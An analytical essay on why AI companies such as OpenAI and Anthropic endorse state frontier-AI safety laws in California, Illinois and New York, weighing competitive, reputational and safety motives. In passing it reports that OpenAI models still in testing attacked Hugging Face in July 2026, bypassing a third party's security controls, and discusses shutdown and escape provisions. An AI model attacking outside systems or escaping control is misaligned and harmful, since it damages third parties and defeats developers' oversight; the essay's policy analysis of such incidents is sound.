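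A fixed compliance cost could benefit a large firm by driving out a smaller competitor. In a hypothetical example, a large firm sells 100 million subscriptions a year at $10 each, a small firm sells 5 million at the same price, and a new law costs each firm $10 million a year. The law costs the large firm 10 cents per subscription and the small firm $2. If the small firm was making $1 on each subscription, it now loses $1 and closes. If the large firm makes $4 on each extra subscription, winning all 5 million brings in $20 million, which leaves it $10 million better off after paying for compliance. It gains as long as it wins more than half of them.

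This mechanism doesn't work under the state laws because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small firm in the example has $50 million, so it would avoid nearly all of the cost and keep its customers. The large firm would be $10 million worse off. Companies that train no model above 10^26 operations have no duties.

Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, nonetheless sees a "regulatory moat" in OpenAI's request that federal rules exempt startups and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gets the moat theory backwards, because a company trying to burden small rivals would want the rules to cover them.

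The burden could still fall unevenly among large developers. Suppose firms A and B each have $1 billion in revenue. A already spends $9 million of the $10 million the law requires, because it publishes safety documents voluntarily, while B spends $2 million. The law costs A another $1 million and B another $8 million. This fits the pattern of support: Anthropic, whose framework scored highest in the 2025 comparison of 12 companies, backs these laws, and Meta has been less supportive. But the $7 million gap is only 0.7% of B's revenue, so it is unlikely to make B raise prices or lose customers. A probably benefits more from no longer looking worse than a competitor that reports nothing.

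These laws largely do not cover the rivals that most threaten the leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, many of them Chinese and cheaper to run, are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but that they "don't have huge moats".

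Other parts of OpenAI's program would raise those rivals' costs. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for stricter export controls on advanced chips, which would make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. It also asks federal agencies to ban frontier systems that haven't passed a recognized safety evaluation, which would shut unevaluated competitors out of government work. OpenAI gives national security reasons for both requests, and these may be sincere. But if the theory of raising rivals' costs explains any of OpenAI's program, it explains these requests much better than the company's support for disclosure laws.

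### Four other explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding stricter laws | Companies endorse a mild law when a strict one is close, and ask for a bar on anything further | Well for New York and the blueprint; less well for the Illinois audits |
| Wanting one rule | Companies accept any uniform law, strict or mild, and resist a duty that only one state imposes | Partly; OpenAI accepted a duty unique to Illinois |
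| Repairing a reputation after the 2026 security incidents | Positions change after July 2026 | Well for OpenAI's requests since August, not for its earlier ones |
| Concern about the risks | Companies support costly rules before they are under pressure, including outside power over their own releases | Better for Anthropic than for OpenAI |

Lehane came close to confirming the theory that OpenAI wanted to avoid stricter laws. He told Politico that in such Democratic states the question was never whether regulation would come, but "what kind." The theory may also explain why OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois, though neither of the earlier laws required them and it had no obvious need to concede them. An audit costs a company of OpenAI's size very little, and the company asked Congress for a ceiling within days of the House vote. OpenAI may have accepted this small, known cost to help secure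 the ceiling, which would protect it from larger, unknown ones.

Developers surely support disclosure laws partly because they would rather follow one rule than deal with several regulators. But that preference can't explain why OpenAI became willing to accept stricter duties. It made the same argument against a patchwork of rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while the duties it would accept grew from voluntary data sharing to yearly audits.

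The security incidents can't explain the first part of the change either, because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in May and published its blueprint in June, before its models attacked Hugging Face in July. But Lehane was already worried about public opinion in May, and told Politico that relatively strong rules could help reverse the growing opposition to AI.

The incidents do explain what OpenAI did next. On August 21 it became the first major developer to request changes to SB 53, Constantin reports, asking California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The extension would cover only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, so an escape that touched no one else's data might not count. In September, according to Nair, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including the two on auditors. The bills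 were already awaiting Newsom's decision, so the endorsement came too late to affect their text.

Real concern about risk is the hardest motive to test, because every company claims it. The best evidence is support for a rule that could stop the company's own products. Anthropic has accepted such a rule, while OpenAI's June blueprint left release decisions with developers. But Anthropic's position is also partly self-interested. A company that thinks its models are safer than its competitors' would expect a government test to delay the competitors more. In February, Anthropic also gave up its own promise to pause, which suggests it will accept a limit on everyone more readily than a limit on itself alone. That is compatible with real concern if the company expects its rivals not to pause.

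OpenAI's record up to 2025 looks mostly like an effort to avoid stricter laws, with concern for its reputation pushing it further since the summer. Anthropic's record is hard to explain without some real concern about safety. Yandle's account fits either motive, since it needs only a coalition in which some members want the law for its own sake and others profit from it. Until Illinois, such a coalition hardly existed in AI, because the safety groups and OpenAI were fighting over nearly every bill.

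### Do endorsements raise the rules or fix them?

Company support can strengthen the rules in a state that has none and weaken them in a state that was about to go further. Illinois had no frontier law, and company support probably helped a bill with a new audit requirement pass easily there. In New York, the companies' preferred text replaced a stronger bill that the legislature had already passed. Both states ended up with the law that large developers already had to follow in California, plus additions the developers could accept.

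The amount of oversight that companies accept can change. In June, OpenAI wanted incident reports for "deployed models". By August it was asking for a law that covered models in testing, and by October it accepted outside technical checks during training and internal use.

A federal ceiling on state rules would have kept the law from adapting to new incidents. If Congress had enacted OpenAI's June blueprint as written, its reporting requirements would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were still in testing. California could not have closed the gap, because the blueprint would have barred states from regulating the same risks. Two months after publishing the blueprint, OpenAI was asking California to close that gap.

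Newsom's November proposals will test the companies' new positions. They include much of what OpenAI and Anthropic offered in October, such as outside testing, wider incident reports and proof that a developer can shut down its models. But the state would set the baseline safety standards instead of "companies themselves", according to the governor's announcement, quoted in Random Lengths News. CalMatters reports that officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act, without first going to court, a step Anthropic wanted to require. Lehane's warnings about technical reviews by states seem aimed at this kind of law. If the legislature passes only the parts that both companies offered, their support will have both strengthened California's rules and limited how far they go.
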